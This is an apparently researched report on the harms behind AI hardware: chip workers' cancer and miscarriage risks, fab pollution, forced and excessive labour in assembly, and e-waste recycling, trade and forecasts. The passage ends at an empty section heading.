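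Writers on AI hardware often repeat this figure, which is correct with some qualifications. It is the average of eleven percentages that range from 16 to 56. Pooling the lists gives nearly the same result, since 796 of the 2,310 entries, or 34 percent, contained a secret ingredient. The largest fab in the country sent nothing, but the three largest workplaces that replied had shares of 39 to 46 percent, so the true figure for advanced chip-making is probably above a third. However, products with secret ingredients made up less than 0.7 percent of the weight of chemicals at most sites, and secret ingredients, most commonly resins, are not necessarily dangerous.

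Some sources also give a figure of 40 percent. One is *Comprehensive Evaluation of Hazardous Chemical Exposure Control System*, a study of two Korean plants that used 428 and 432 products. Two workplaces in the survey by Yoon and colleagues used exactly the same numbers of products, so the study almost certainly covers the same plants and does not independently confirm the survey.

The secrecy adds to a wider lack of information about workers' exposure. Only 29 percent of the known ingredients had an occupational exposure limit, the concentration in air that a worker's exposure should not exceed. Korean employers measure workplace air against those limits, so a substance without one can easily go unmeasured. Some products can also produce new substances in use. Photoresist, for instance, may give off benzene, a known cause of leukaemia, when it breaks down.

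Korean law already required suppliers to describe the hazards of secret ingredients, but the government had no effective way to check the descriptions. Since January 2020, suppliers have had to report the hazards to the labour ministry before they can keep an ingredient secret.

Yoon and colleagues did not show that any of these chemicals had made anyone ill, and said that earlier research offered no conclusive proof. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites them for the claim that many fab chemicals have a proven causal link to occupational disease. The survey supports the weaker but still serious claim that workers handled known carcinogens and substances toxic to reproduction, and often could not find out what else was in the products they used.

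### The Samsung cases

Hwang Yu-mi, who cleaned wafers at a Samsung chip plant, died of acute myeloid leukaemia in 2007, aged 22. The disease mostly affects people over 60. Her father, Hwang Sang-gi, learned that other Samsung workers had also fallen ill, and he helped to found Banolim, a group that campaigned for them.

South Korea's workers' compensation service refused the family's claim. *Malignant Lymphohematopoietic Disorders in Korean Semiconductor Industry* (2011) describes how government investigators, at the service's request, examined seven cases of blood disease at the company. They found very low levels of benzene, radiation and other known causes of leukaemia, and did not attribute the illnesses to these exposures. In 2011 a court disagreed and awarded compensation. Other workers also filed claims. *Occupational Characteristics of Semiconductor Workers with Cancer and Rare Diseases*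 covers 55 of them, of whom 18 won compensation, eight only after a court order.

Samsung settled with the campaigners in November 2018. Meyer (2018) reported in *Samsung Apologizes for Cancer, Multiple Sclerosis and Miscarriage among Factory Workers* that the company's co-president formally apologized. Samsung agreed to pay up to 150 million won (about $130,000) per case for 16 kinds of cancer, certain other diseases, miscarriages and congenital illness in workers' children. Payments run until 2028. The company also gave 50 billion won to the national safety agency.

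DW reported that campaigners believed the work had made about 240 people ill, while the South China Morning Post's *After 10-year battle, Samsung apologises to workers who developed cancer* put their count at 320. Nobody had checked each case against a medical standard.

Android Authority noted that Samsung's apology stopped short of accepting working conditions as the direct cause of workers' illnesses, so the settlement doesn't prove causation, though it isn't a denial either. Compensation awards don't prove causation either, because courts can find for a worker on evidence that would not satisfy an epidemiologist. *Characteristics of Workers' Compensation Claims in South Korea's Electronics Industry* (Koh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that cancer made up 51.5 percent of compensated diseases among chip workers between 2013 and 2022, and that leukaemia was the most common cancer. However,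 a decade of publicity about leukaemia probably encouraged people with that disease to claim.

### Do chip workers get more cancer?

To answer this, researchers follow a cohort, a defined group of workers, and count how many fall ill or die. They then calculate how many would have done so at the rates of some comparison group. For deaths, the result is the standardised mortality ratio (SMR):

SMR = O / Σ nᵢrᵢ

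Here O is the number of deaths in the cohort, nᵢ is the total years that workers spent in age group i, and rᵢ is the death rate of people of that age and sex in the comparison group. An SMR of 2 means twice as many deaths as expected. Researchers calculate a standardised incidence ratio for new cases in the same way.

South Korea's safety agency ran the largest such study, *반도체 제조공정 노동자에 대한 건강실태 역학조사* (an epidemiological survey of chip workers' health), by 김, 이 and colleagues (2019). They traced cancer among 201,057 current and former employees of six companies, about half of them from Samsung, by matching personnel files to the national cancer registry up to 2015 and to death records up to 2016. The results for women are below, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets. If an interval includes 1, chance could plausibly explain the difference.

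| Women in chip companies | Number | Ratio to general population | Ratio to all insured workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases of leukaemia | 32 | 1.19 (0.82–1.68) | 1.55 (1.06–2.18) |
| Deaths from leukaemia | 23 | 1.71 (1.08–2.56) | 2.30 (1.45–3.45) |
| New cases of non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 37 | 1.71 (1.20–2.36) | 1.92 (1.35–2.64) |
| Deaths from non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 11 | 2.52 (1.26–4.51) | 3.68 (1.84–6.59) |

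The excess is small in absolute terms. The ratios imply roughly 16 more deaths from the two diseases over nearly two decades than would be expected at the death rates of women in general, or 21 more than at those of other female employees.

The two columns differ because of the healthy-worker effect. Seriously ill people rarely get factory jobs, so almost any workforce looks healthier than the whole population, and the comparison can hide a real hazard. The effect is strong in chip-making because companies hire young, fit people. Lee, Cho and Shin (2023), in *Lymphohematopoietic cancer mortality among Korean semiconductor manufacturing workers*, found that men at one company died at 24 percent of the national rate for their age. Comparing chip workers with other workers removes part of this bias, so the second column is the better guide.

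Lee and colleagues followed 65,782 people at that company and divided them by job. Eight female operators died of leukaemia, compared with 2.7 expected from national rates, an SMR of 2.92 (1.26 to 5.76). Male engineers and office workers showed no clear excess. No female office worker died of leukaemia, but only 0.4 deaths were expected, so this is almost no evidence about their risk. The paper does not name the company, but the company's first chip line, like Samsung's, opened at Giheung in 1983. The two cohorts probably share many deaths, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

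The reported standardised mortality ratio (SMR) for leukaemia among female operators hired before 2005 was 14.5. This very high figure needs caution because it implies that fewer than half a death was expected among the earlier recruits and over two among the later ones, even though the earlier recruits had been observed for longer.

#### Why the cause remains in dispute

Elsewhere, most researchers have found no excess. *Semiconductor Work, Leukemia, and Cancer Risk* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2022) combined nine studies from Asia, Europe and the United States. Fab workers had about the same risk of leukaemia as colleagues outside the fab, with a relative risk of 1.02 (0.74 to 1.41). The healthy-worker effect can't easily explain that result, because both groups had gone through the same hiring process. But the reviewers rated seven of the nine studies as low quality and declined to conclude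 that the work was safe. Their review also leaves out the longer Korean follow-up.

The US chip industry has relied on one of the larger studies, in which Vanderbilt University researchers examined about 100,000 workers at US chip companies. Cancer death rates were about a quarter below the national rate among both fab and non-fab workers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the US trade body, welcomed the findings, and Evertiq quotes its president emeritus as saying that member companies had supported several such studies. Company support is a reason to read the methods closely, but the comparison between fab and non-fab workers is sound.

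Both sets of findings may well be right. American and Korean fabs used different chemical mixtures at different times, and Korean operators were mostly women who started work at around 20. Blood cancers are also so rare at that age that even a cohort of 65,000 people has only a few cases, and one or two extra deaths can change the ratio substantially.

A record of what each worker breathed would settle whether the work made them ill, but nobody has one for the crucial years. The Korean safety agency's team reviewed 124,102 air measurements, nearly all of which were below a tenth of the legal limit or too low to detect. But the measurements began in 2013, long after most of the sick had started work, and inspectors took them only once or twice a year. They did not cover radiation, magnetic fields or the products of overheated chemicals. Of the 2,014 products whose safety sheets the team examined,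 40 percent contained trade secrets.

The cohort also missed some people at risk. Personnel files went back only to 1998, so it excluded people who had left by then, perhaps because they were ill. It also excluded contractors' employees, who do much of the maintenance that involves opening the machines. Both gaps probably led to an underestimate of the risk.

There is circumstantial evidence for a cause inside the fab. The excess was concentrated among operators and people hired before 2011, and was higher at older sites. Better screening might explain some of the extra thyroid cancers the team found, but it is a poor explanation for extra deaths from leukaemia. In the agency's announcement, reported in KIHA's *산업보건 주요뉴스* (2019), officials said they had found no specific cause but that the working environment had probably contributed. That seems a fair reading, but it concerns older Korean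 fabs and is weak evidence about the risk in a newly opened plant.

### Miscarriage

Miscarriage is easier to study than cancer because it is common and happens within months of exposure. The evidence of higher risk in early fabs is fairly strong. *Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) pooled six studies of women who worked between 1980 and 1993. Fab workers had 1.29 times the risk of women outside the fab (1.05 to 1.57), and those in lithography had about 1.4 times the risk of women in offices and other processes.

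Suspicion fell on ethylene glycol ethers, solvents that manufacturers put in photoresist and that damage reproduction in animals. The pooled estimate for women exposed to them was 1.43, with an interval from 0.95 to 2.16, so it was not conclusive. Three of these solvents, including 2-ethoxyethanol and 2-methoxyethanol, were still in the 2015 product lists that Korean workplaces gave to Yoon and colleagues, although the industry is generally said to have phased them out. The lists show that the solvents were present, but not how much of them anyone breathed.

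Later Korean studies disagree. *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry* (Kim, Kim and Lim, 2015) used national health insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 for the women at the three largest microelectronics companies, about 39,000 a year. Women in their twenties received treatment for miscarriage 1.37 times as often as bank employees of the same age (1.10 to 1.70), and 1.57 times as often as women without jobs. For women in their thirties, the difference from bank employees could have been due to chance. The study counted miscarriages per woman instead of per pregnancy, so if the factory workers became pregnant more often than the bank employees, they would also miscarry more often even without any hazard at work.

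In *The relationship between spontaneous abortion and female workers in the semiconductor industry*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2017) asked 2,242 women at two plants about 4,037 pregnancies. Miscarriages ended 12.6 percent of pregnancies among fab workers, 14.5 percent among packaging workers and 11.1 percent among clerical workers, but the differences were not statistically significant. Among women who had conceived by 2008, packaging workers had 2.21 times the odds of miscarriage that clerical workers had. However, the confidence interval started at 1.01, and the researchers had tried several subdivisions of the data.

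The researchers surveyed only current employees, so they missed women who had miscarried and then left. They also put field engineers, some of whom may have been exposed themselves, in the clerical group. Either choice could hide a real difference. The risk in early fabs is reasonably well established, but the risk in recent ones is an open question.

### Water, gases and forever chemicals

Solvents from electronics plants have reached groundwater in several countries. Residents of Silicon Valley were the first to discover such pollution, which was then found in Japan in the 1980s and in Taiwan after 1990. In 2015 a Taiwanese court ordered the owner of RCA, an American electronics maker, to pay $18 million to former workers and their families over polluted groundwater.

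Chip factories still spill waste. In January 2022, officials in Austin, Texas, learned that a Samsung factory had been leaking acidic waste into a stream, possibly for more than three months. Samsung estimated the amount at up to 763,000 gallons (nearly three million litres). City biologists found almost nothing alive in the affected tributary.

Fabs also use a lot of water. TSMC used about 100 million cubic metres in 2023 and shipped about 12 million standard wafers, which is about eight tonnes of water per wafer, or 120 tonnes per square metre of wafer. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues write that a square metre takes thousands of tonnes, which looks too high even if one counts the water a fab reuses.

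Whether chip factories' water use does harm depends on the place and the year. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating about 74,000 hectares of farmland so that homes and factories could keep their supply, and it compensated the farmers. Farming normally takes some 70 percent of the island's water, so the fabs didn't cause the shortage, but the farmers gave up their crops partly to keep the fabs running.

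The fluorinated gases used in etching and chamber cleaning harm the climate rather than people living nearby. Over a century, a tonne of nitrogen trifluoride warms the planet as much as about 17,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and carbon tetrafluoride stays in the air for some 50,000 years. Fabs destroy much of the gas in burners before it reaches the chimney. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates in its recent inventories that American electronics plants emit these gases in amounts equivalent to roughly five million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than 0.1% of national emissions.

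The evidence on PFAS is patchier. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) says that chip-makers have phased out PFOS and PFOA, the two best-known PFAS that raise serious health concerns, and that the industry accounts for only a small fraction of all PFAS use and releases. That may well be true, since textiles, firefighting foam and non-stick coatings also use PFAS. But one stated aim of the industry's PFAS consortium is to quantify the industry's releases, which suggests the total is still uncertain.

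Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling (2021) tested wastewater from three American electronics fabs. Routinely tested PFAS totalled a few hundred nanograms per litre at each plant, but the totals rose many times over when the chemists included compounds outside the standard list. The American limit for PFOA in drinking water is 4 nanograms per litre, though nobody drinks this wastewater undiluted. Tests for the phased-out substances alone will therefore miss most of the PFAS that a fab now discharges.

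### Assembly and the length of the working week

Final assembly needs many workers for short periods, because sales of a new phone peak within weeks of its launch. Factories meet the peak with overtime and temporary staff. Chinese law limits overtime to 36 hours a month, while the Responsible Business Alliance's code allows a 60-hour week. That week amounts to about 87 hours of overtime a month, more than twice the legal limit, so a factory can meet the code's limit on hours and still break the law.

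China Labor Watch, a campaign group based in New York, sent investigators into Foxconn's iPhone plant in Zhengzhou in 2025. They reported working weeks of 60 to 75 hours during peak production. Agency workers made up more than half the workforce, though Chinese law limits them to a tenth, and the agencies withheld part of their pay to stop them leaving early. Apple replied that it holds suppliers to strict labour standards.

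Many assembly workers want overtime because their basic pay is close to the legal minimum and they moved to the city to save money. But workers who would lose a month's bonus by leaving are not free to refuse overtime.

Student interns have even less choice. Chinese vocational schools require work experience, and some have sent whole classes to electronics factories, whatever the students were studying. In 2017 the *Financial Times* reported that students at Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant were working 11-hour days on the iPhone X to earn the certificate they needed to graduate. One had been training to be a train attendant. Apple and Foxconn confirmed that students had worked overtime, which the rules for interns forbid, but said the overtime was voluntary.

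### Debt bondage in Malaysia

Malaysia packages and tests about 13 percent of the world's chips, and its electronics factories rely on migrants from countries such as Nepal, Bangladesh and Indonesia. Debt bondage there usually begins before workers leave home, when they borrow to pay a recruiter's fee that often equals several months' wages. Their work permits tie them to a single employer, so they can't legally change jobs. The employer may also hold their passports, which prevents them from going home, and interest on their loans builds up if they stop earning.

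Verité, an American labour-rights organisation, interviewed 501 electronics workers across Malaysia for a 2014 study funded by the US Department of Labor. It judged 28 percent of them to be in forced labour, meaning that it found signs of both involuntary work and a penalty for leaving. Among the migrants, 92 percent had paid recruitment fees, which many brands have since told suppliers to repay. Verité could not draw a random sample of the whole workforce, so the 28 percent is only a rough guide to the industry, and it is now more than a decade old. Even so, the study made it hard to blame forced labour in electronics on a few rogue employers.

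### Uyghur workers

The Chinese government runs programmes that move Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities from Xinjiang to factories elsewhere in the country. In *Uyghurs for Sale* (2020), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that the programmes had moved more than 80,000 people between 2017 and 2019. It linked their workplaces to the supply chains of 82 brands, several of them in electronics. In one case, 560 workers from Xinjiang went to factories in Henan province, including Foxconn's Zhengzhou plant.

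The institute argued that these transfers amount to forced labour because refusing is dangerous. Officials had detained very large numbers of Uyghurs in camps, recruiters worked to government quotas, and at some factories workers lived under guard and attended political classes after shifts. China says that the workers sign contracts freely and that the programmes reduce poverty.

The institute relied mainly on Chinese state media, official notices and company documents. These are good evidence that the transfers happened, because the authorities advertised them, but weaker evidence of what any one worker wanted. Interviews can't settle that either, because workers may be punished for their answers. Some who went probably did want the wages, but an outsider can't treat a signed contract as consent when the state detains people for disobedience.

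A 2025 investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the *New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* found that transfers to dozens of factories across China were continuing. Practices at individual plants can change, however. China Labor Watch reported the same year that recruiters at Foxconn's Zhengzhou site were turning Uyghurs away, which is discrimination rather than forced labour.

### The factories that build servers

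Most of these investigations concern phones and other consumer goods. The most detailed one on servers, *Servants of Servers* (2015) by the Danish investigative group Danwatch, predates the AI boom. Danwatch described thousands of students assembling servers at a Wistron plant in Zhongshan, in southern China, for brands including HP and Dell. Students said their schools would withhold their diplomas if they refused.

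Wistron now builds AI hardware for NVIDIA, but that doesn't show that students make it. Much of the work has moved to Taiwan, Mexico and the United States, where vocational schools do not supply labour in this way. Outside investigators have published little about conditions in the newer plants, and NVIDIA's published supplier audit findings don't name factories.

Taiwan's electronics companies employ many migrants from Vietnam, the Philippines and Indonesia, and Taiwanese law allows brokers to charge them a monthly service fee, on top of whatever they paid a recruiter at home. A migrant who assembles servers there can therefore arrive with the same kind of debt that Verité found in Malaysia, even if every employer and broker in Taiwan obeys the law.

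## What happens when computing equipment is discarded?

Owners resell some old computers and phones and leave others in drawers. Formal recyclers recover steel, copper and gold from some of the rest, while informal recyclers burn cables and heat circuit boards to extract the same metals. Lead from this work has got into the blood of children in Guiyu, a recycling town in southern China. Researchers disagree about how much of the waste in poor countries comes from rich ones, and their forecasts of the waste from AI differ by up to a factor of 100.

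### How much e-waste there is

E-waste includes almost anything with a plug or a battery, so most of it isn't computers. The latest world figures, published by two UN agencies in *The Global E-waste Monitor 2024* (2024), are for 2022. The world generated 62 million tonnes that year, up from 34 million in 2010. Formal systems collected and recycled 13.8 million tonnes of the 2022 total, or 22.3 percent. The agencies expect 82 million tonnes in 2030, and if present trends continue, the formally recycled share will fall to 20 percent.

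Small IT and telecoms equipment, such as phones and desktop computers, accounted for about 5 million tonnes. Screens, a category that includes laptops, tablets and televisions, accounted for another 5.9 million. Computing equipment therefore probably makes up less than a fifth of the total. These figures leave out batteries. UNITAR (2026), the UN's training and research institute, counted 15.6 million tonnes of spent batteries in 2024, though many came from vehicles.

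Nobody weighs the 62 million tonnes. Statisticians calculate the figure from sales and lifetimes:

W(n) = Σₜ S(t) · p(n − t)

Here W(n) is the waste in year n, S(t) is the weight of equipment sold in year t, and p(k) is the share of products that owners discard k years after buying them. If a country sold 10,000 tonnes of laptops in 2018 and owners discard a fifth of laptops four years after buying them, those laptops add 2,000 tonnes to the waste of 2022. EU countries collected 12.3 kilograms of e-waste per person in 2024 and sold 32.4 kilograms of new equipment per person, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's growing tech demand fuels e-waste surge, but collection lags behind* (2026). The difference is not all missing waste, because people are still using much of what they have bought.

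Subtracting the formally recycled tonnage from the total leaves about 48 million tonnes. The UN agencies estimate that 14 million of these went into ordinary rubbish bins, mostly on the way to landfill. Dealers outside the official schemes handled another 16 million in countries with recycling plants, and informal workers handled most of the remaining 18 million in countries without them. Because countries report the weight they formally recycle, any error in the assumed lifetimes affects only the 48 million figure. If the total were 10 percent too high, that figure would be about 13 percent too high.

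Some unrecorded waste is still recycled. The Monitor estimates that the dealers and informal workers recovered about 13 million tonnes of metal, more than twice as much as the formal plants. Most of it was probably iron, and they usually recovered it without first removing the hazardous parts.

### What happens to a server or a laptop

Operators discard parts of a server long before they retire it. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a paper on sorting data-centre hardware by image recognition, notes that drives, memory modules, power supplies and fans wear out, and that operators replace accelerators at every upgrade. When operators retire the whole server, they may move it to lighter work or pass it to an asset-disposal firm, which wipes or destroys the drives and resells what it can. Schön and colleagues found that operators often retire servers that still work, and that some shred them for fear of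 leaking data.

A laptop often sits in a cupboard for years before it is discarded. Its owner may worry about the files on it or not know where to take it.

A formal recycler removes the batteries and other hazardous parts, then shreds the rest. Magnets pull out the steel, and other machines separate the aluminium. The circuit boards go to a copper smelter, where the molten copper dissolves the gold, silver and palladium, which the plant later separates. Tantalum instead oxidises and ends up in the slag, so most of the tantalum mined at Rubaya is used in one device and then lost. Recycling meets only about 1 percent of the demand for rare earths.

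Recycling rates measured by weight can hide the loss of scarce metals. One European waste company reported reusing or recycling 81 percent of the mass of the servers it collected, but Schön and colleagues warn that this figure probably reflects bulk materials. Servers are mostly steel and aluminium, so a recycler could reach 81 percent without recovering any of the scarcer metals.

### What informal recycling releases

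In cities without such plants, collectors go door to door buying old equipment. They sell anything that works or can be repaired to repairers, then take the rest apart by hand. Dismantling is fairly safe compared with the next steps, which extract the metal.

Burning cables is the quickest way to free copper from its insulation, which is often PVC, a plastic that is more than half chlorine by weight. PVC gives off hydrogen chloride as it burns, and chlorine combines with partly burnt carbon to form dioxins and furans, which can cause cancer and disrupt hormones. Copper speeds up that reaction, so cable fires produce unusually large amounts of dioxins. Workers in Ghana have also used foam from old refrigerators as fuel, which gives off additional fumes.

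Workers heat circuit boards over coal stoves or hotplates until the solder melts and they can remove the chips for resale. The solder in older boards contains lead, which escapes as fumes and settles as dust. The boards also contain brominated flame retardants, which vaporise or turn into brominated dioxins. Leung, Duzgoren-Aydin and colleagues (2008) collected dust from the floors of board workshops in Guiyu and found that lead made up about 11 percent of its weight.

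To get the gold, workers soak chips and connectors in a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid:

Au + HNO₃ + 4HCl → HAuCl₄ + NO + 2H₂O

The nitric oxide reacts with air to form brown, choking nitrogen dioxide. Workers can then precipitate the gold with another chemical, but the spent acid still holds copper, nickel, lead and other metals, and workshops have often dumped it into the nearest river. Acid leaching also loses much of the gold that a smelter would recover.

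### Blood lead at Guiyu and Agbogbloshie

Lead is the best-studied of these pollutants because a blood test measures it directly and it harms children's brains at low doses. The World Health Organization recommends looking for the source of exposure when a person's blood contains at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre.

Huo, Peng and colleagues (2007) measured blood lead in 226 children under six, 165 from Guiyu and 61 from Chendian, a neighbouring town with no e-waste industry. The average was 15.3 micrograms per decilitre in Guiyu and 9.9 in Chendian. In Guiyu 82 percent of the children were above 10, compared with 38 percent in Chendian. Levels were also higher where there were more e-waste workshops, which makes it less likely that some other difference between the towns explains the gap.

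Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005) pooled data on 1,333 children from seven long-running studies and measured how IQ falls as blood lead rises. Their curve implies that the difference in blood lead between the two towns lowers a child's IQ by a little over one point on average. The loss looks small partly because the children in Chendian were also badly exposed. Their lead may have come from leaded petrol, other industries or pollution that drifted over from Guiyu. If it came from Guiyu, the comparison understates the harm.

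Blood lead levels in Guiyu later fell. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2014) tested 842 children under 11 between 2011 and 2013 and found an average of 7.1 micrograms per decilitre in Guiyu and 5.9 in Haojiang, a different comparison area from the one in the earlier study. Children with e-waste piles or workshops near their homes had more than twice the odds of a high level. The authorities moved the workshops into an industrial park in 2015, so neither study describes the town today. Both studies come from the same group at Shantou University, which has done most of the research on Guiyu.

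The evidence from Agbogbloshie, a scrapyard in Accra, Ghana, is less consistent. Wittsiepe, Feldt and colleagues (2017) tested the blood of 75 people at the yard and 40 in a suburb without e-waste work. The median lead level was 8.9 micrograms per decilitre at the yard and 4.1 in the suburb. Amankwaa, Adovor Tsikudo and Bowman (2017) took 128 samples and found similar average levels in e-waste workers (3.49) and people with other jobs there (3.54). The people who burned cables tended to have the highest levels.

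Their comparison group was mostly women who sold food and other goods at the yard and breathed the same smoke. So the similar averages may mean the pollution reached everybody, as Amankwaa and her co-authors concluded. It is harder to explain why the two teams found such different levels in workers at the same site. They may have sampled workers in different jobs, or their laboratories may have differed. Ghana's government demolished the yard in 2021, and some of the burning moved to other parts of the city.

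### What the Basel Convention controls

The Basel Convention, an international treaty on trade in hazardous waste, dates from 1989 and took effect in 1992. Its main tool is prior informed consent, which requires the exporting country to notify the importing country and any country on the route, and wait for their written agreement, before a shipment leaves. The exporter also needs a contract that provides for environmentally sound treatment of the waste. The exporting country must take back any shipment that breaks the rules through the exporter's fault.

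A later amendment, in force since 2019, bans exports of hazardous waste from richer countries to poorer ones, but it binds only the countries that have accepted it. Some trade in waste is useful, however. The Basel Convention Secretariat's *Focus on the transboundary movements of wastes* (2020) notes that some countries lack the plants to treat their own waste safely. Ghana has no smelter that can refine circuit boards, so its recyclers do less harm by exporting them.

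Exporters could previously avoid the consent procedure by classing e-waste as non-hazardous. Ghana and Switzerland proposed closing this gap, and since 1 January 2025 the procedure has covered all e-waste. It doesn't cover working equipment meant for reuse, because that isn't waste. Customs codes don't separate new equipment from used, so an exporter can still declare a container of broken monitors as second-hand goods, and an inspector has to open the container and test the monitors to find out.

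The United States signed the Basel Convention but never ratified it. It also has no general federal law on e-waste, as *The Mitigation of AI Data Center E-Waste on the Federal Level* (2025) explains, although about half the states have their own rules. Countries in the treaty generally may not accept e-waste from a non-member without a special agreement, so a shipment can be legal to export from the United States but illegal to import into Malaysia.

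The e-waste trade continues. Fortune (2025) reports that the Basel Action Network, a campaign group in Seattle, spent two years investigating American exporters and identified at least ten that shipped used electronics to Asia and the Middle East. The group estimated that about 33,000 tonnes a month left American ports. In May 2025 Thai officials displayed e-waste from the United States that they had seized at Bangkok's port, where it had arrived as scrap metal. The seizure is proof of one illegal shipment. The group's estimate relies on trade records, so it includes some equipment that buyers went on to use. The records end in early 2025, too soon to show whether the new rules have changed anything.

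### The dispute over dumping

Writers on technology often describe e-waste as rubbish that rich countries dump on poor ones. Muldoon and colleagues, for instance, write that operators' old AI infrastructure ends up in landfill. The Basel Action Network made the broader account famous in 2002 with *Exporting Harm*, a report on Guiyu. It quoted industry sources who estimated that 50 to 80 percent of the e-waste collected for recycling in the western United States went to Asia.

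Josh Lepawsky, a Canadian geographer, has been the most persistent critic of this account. In a 2015 article he used UN trade data to show that shipments from richer to poorer countries fell from about 35 percent of the recorded trade in 1996 to under 1 percent in 2012. Much of the trade ran between poorer countries or within regions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the customs code he used mainly covers spent batteries and excludes broken computers declared as second-hand goods.

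His evidence on reuse is stronger. He and Mostaem Billah followed old electronics through Dhaka, in Bangladesh, where traders, repairers and dismantlers found a buyer for almost every part. Other researchers have found similar trades elsewhere. Kahhat and Williams (2009) calculated from import prices that at least 85 percent of the used computers entering Peru were reused. A 2011 assessment for the Basel Convention found that about 30 percent of second-hand equipment arriving in Ghana didn't work, and that local repairers fixed half of what was broken. Inspectors at the ports of Lagos, in Nigeria, later found that at least 19 percent of the used equipment arriving there failed a basic test.

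According to these figures, the trade is in usable goods with a good deal of waste mixed in. But even a usable ten-year-old computer may run for only three more years in Accra and then need disposal in a city with no plant to take it. "Dumping" is the wrong word, because the Ghanaian buyer got something of value, but the first owner has still passed on the problem of disposing of it.

Estimates of how much electronic waste rich countries export vary widely. Duan, Miller and colleagues (2013) estimated that the United States exported about 3 percent, by weight, of the used electronics it collected in 2010. When the Basel Action Network hid tracking devices in about 200 old monitors and printers, roughly a third went abroad. Trackers can detect shipments missing from customs records, but the group chose broken, low-value equipment, which dishonest recyclers are most likely to export. The true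 share is probably between these two figures.

The best global estimate, from *The Global Transboundary E-waste Flows Monitor 2022* (2022), is that 5.1 million tonnes of used electronics and e-waste crossed borders in 2019, 3.3 million of them without controls. According to the later Monitor, between 33 and 70 percent of the uncontrolled shipments may be waste declared as used goods, which would be 1.1 to 2.3 million tonnes, or 2 to 4 percent of the year's e-waste. Exports therefore can't account for most of the world's badly treated e-waste, though even a million tonnes is a lot for the few places that receive it.

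Lepawsky also objects that the argument starts too late in the machine's life. In *Reassembling Rubbish* (2018) he argued that mining and manufacturing produce far more waste than consumers ever throw away, so no amount of household recycling can solve the problem. An estimate from Avfall Sverige, the Swedish waste association, supports him. It found in 2015 that making a laptop leaves about 1,200 kilograms of waste, several hundred times the laptop's weight. But weight is a poor guide to harm. Much of that waste is rock, and a tonne of rock in a well-kept heap does less damage than a kilogram of lead dust in a house. Lepawsky's point is a good reason to worry about mines and factories, but it doesn't make the harm in Guiyu any less serious.

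### How much waste will AI add?

Most writers on AI and e-waste repeat the estimate by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Nature Computational Science*. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' summary, *Generative AI is creating looming e-waste challenges* (2024), they estimated the tonnes of hardware by projecting how much computing generative AI would need, calculating how many servers would supply it, and assuming that operators would discard each server after three years.

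Wang and colleagues ran four scenarios for e-waste from generative AI. *Garbage Out*, a newsletter article, gives the growth rates. In the lowest scenario, hardware output grows by 41 percent a year. In the others, demand for computing grows by 85, 115 or 136 percent. Total e-waste from 2020 to 2030 is between 1.2 and 5.0 million tonnes across the scenarios. The yearly amount rises from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to between 0.4 and 2.5 million tonnes in 2030. Wang and colleagues called these "initial gross estimates", according to Government Technology's *How much e-waste is GenAI expected to create by 2030?*

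Resource Recycling (2024), a trade magazine, reports the study's finding that one more year of use in less demanding work would cut the waste by 62 percent. The saving is this large mostly because purchases are growing fast. With a three-year life, the servers retired in any year are those bought three years earlier. If purchases grow at a yearly rate g, keeping servers for a fourth year divides each year's waste by 1 + g. At 136 percent growth this removes 58 percent of the waste, and at 41 percent growth only 29 percent. Much of the waste counted as saved is only delayed until after 2030, when the count has ended.

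In February 2026, De Vries-Gao, a data scientist in Amsterdam, published a lower estimate of 131,000 to 224,800 tonnes a year by 2030. VU Amsterdam's *New estimate of AI e-waste* (2026) compares this to the yearly e-waste of Denmark or Norway. De Vries-Gao started from the number of AI chips that TSMC could package, because forecast demand can exceed what factories can make. According to Resource Recycling (2026), he also found that recent AI chips have a median useful life of about four years and considered four to six years reasonable for servers.

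The magazine describes this as a tenth of the earlier projection. That is true of the top of each range, but the bottom of his range is a third of the bottom of theirs. It is also uncertain whether servers will last longer. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development as a reason. An estimate that counts whole servers can also miss the parts that operators replace while a server is in use.

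The Basel Action Network's *AI E-Waste May be 40 to 60 Times What Has Been Estimated* (2026) gives by far the highest figure. It also counts the power, cooling, storage and network equipment in data centres, and the phones and computers that people might replace early because of AI.

| Estimate | E-waste per year by 2030 | Share of the 82 million tonnes expected | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
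| De Vries-Gao | 0.13–0.22 million tonnes | 0.2–0.3% | AI servers, kept four to six years |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.4–2.5 million tonnes | 0.5–3% | Generative AI servers, kept three years |
| Basel Action Network | 8.6–13.1 million tonnes | 10–16% | All data-centre equipment, plus devices replaced early elsewhere |

Counting cooling and power equipment is fair because it also becomes waste. The group says servers and racks make up about 13 percent of a data centre's equipment by weight. Scaling up De Vries-Gao's estimate to match gives only 1.0 to 1.7 million tonnes, which is still an overestimate because cooling and power systems usually last longer than servers. The rest of the gap must come from the group's assumptions about how much gets built and how many people will throw away a working phone or laptop because of AI, which is the hardest part to forecast. De Vries-Gao's estimate is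 the best guide to the servers themselves, but the companies that run them don't publish how many they have or when they replace them, so outsiders can't check it.

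## How is a harm traced from a mine or factory to a product?

Investigators trace a harm by joining records that each cover one stage, such as a smuggler's account of a sale, a customs entry for a shipment and a company's list of smelters. For coltan from Rubaya, the Congolese mines under M23's control, the evidence is strong for the journey to Rwanda and weaker for each later sale. Some of that coltan almost certainly ends up in electronics. NVIDIA and Microsoft have smelters in their supply chains that probably processed it, but nobody can show that a particular GPU contains any. Factory harms are easier to connect to a brand, because few assemblers can hide which brands they work for. These harms are hard to find, though, because the audits that brands rely on often miss them.

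### What each kind of evidence can prove

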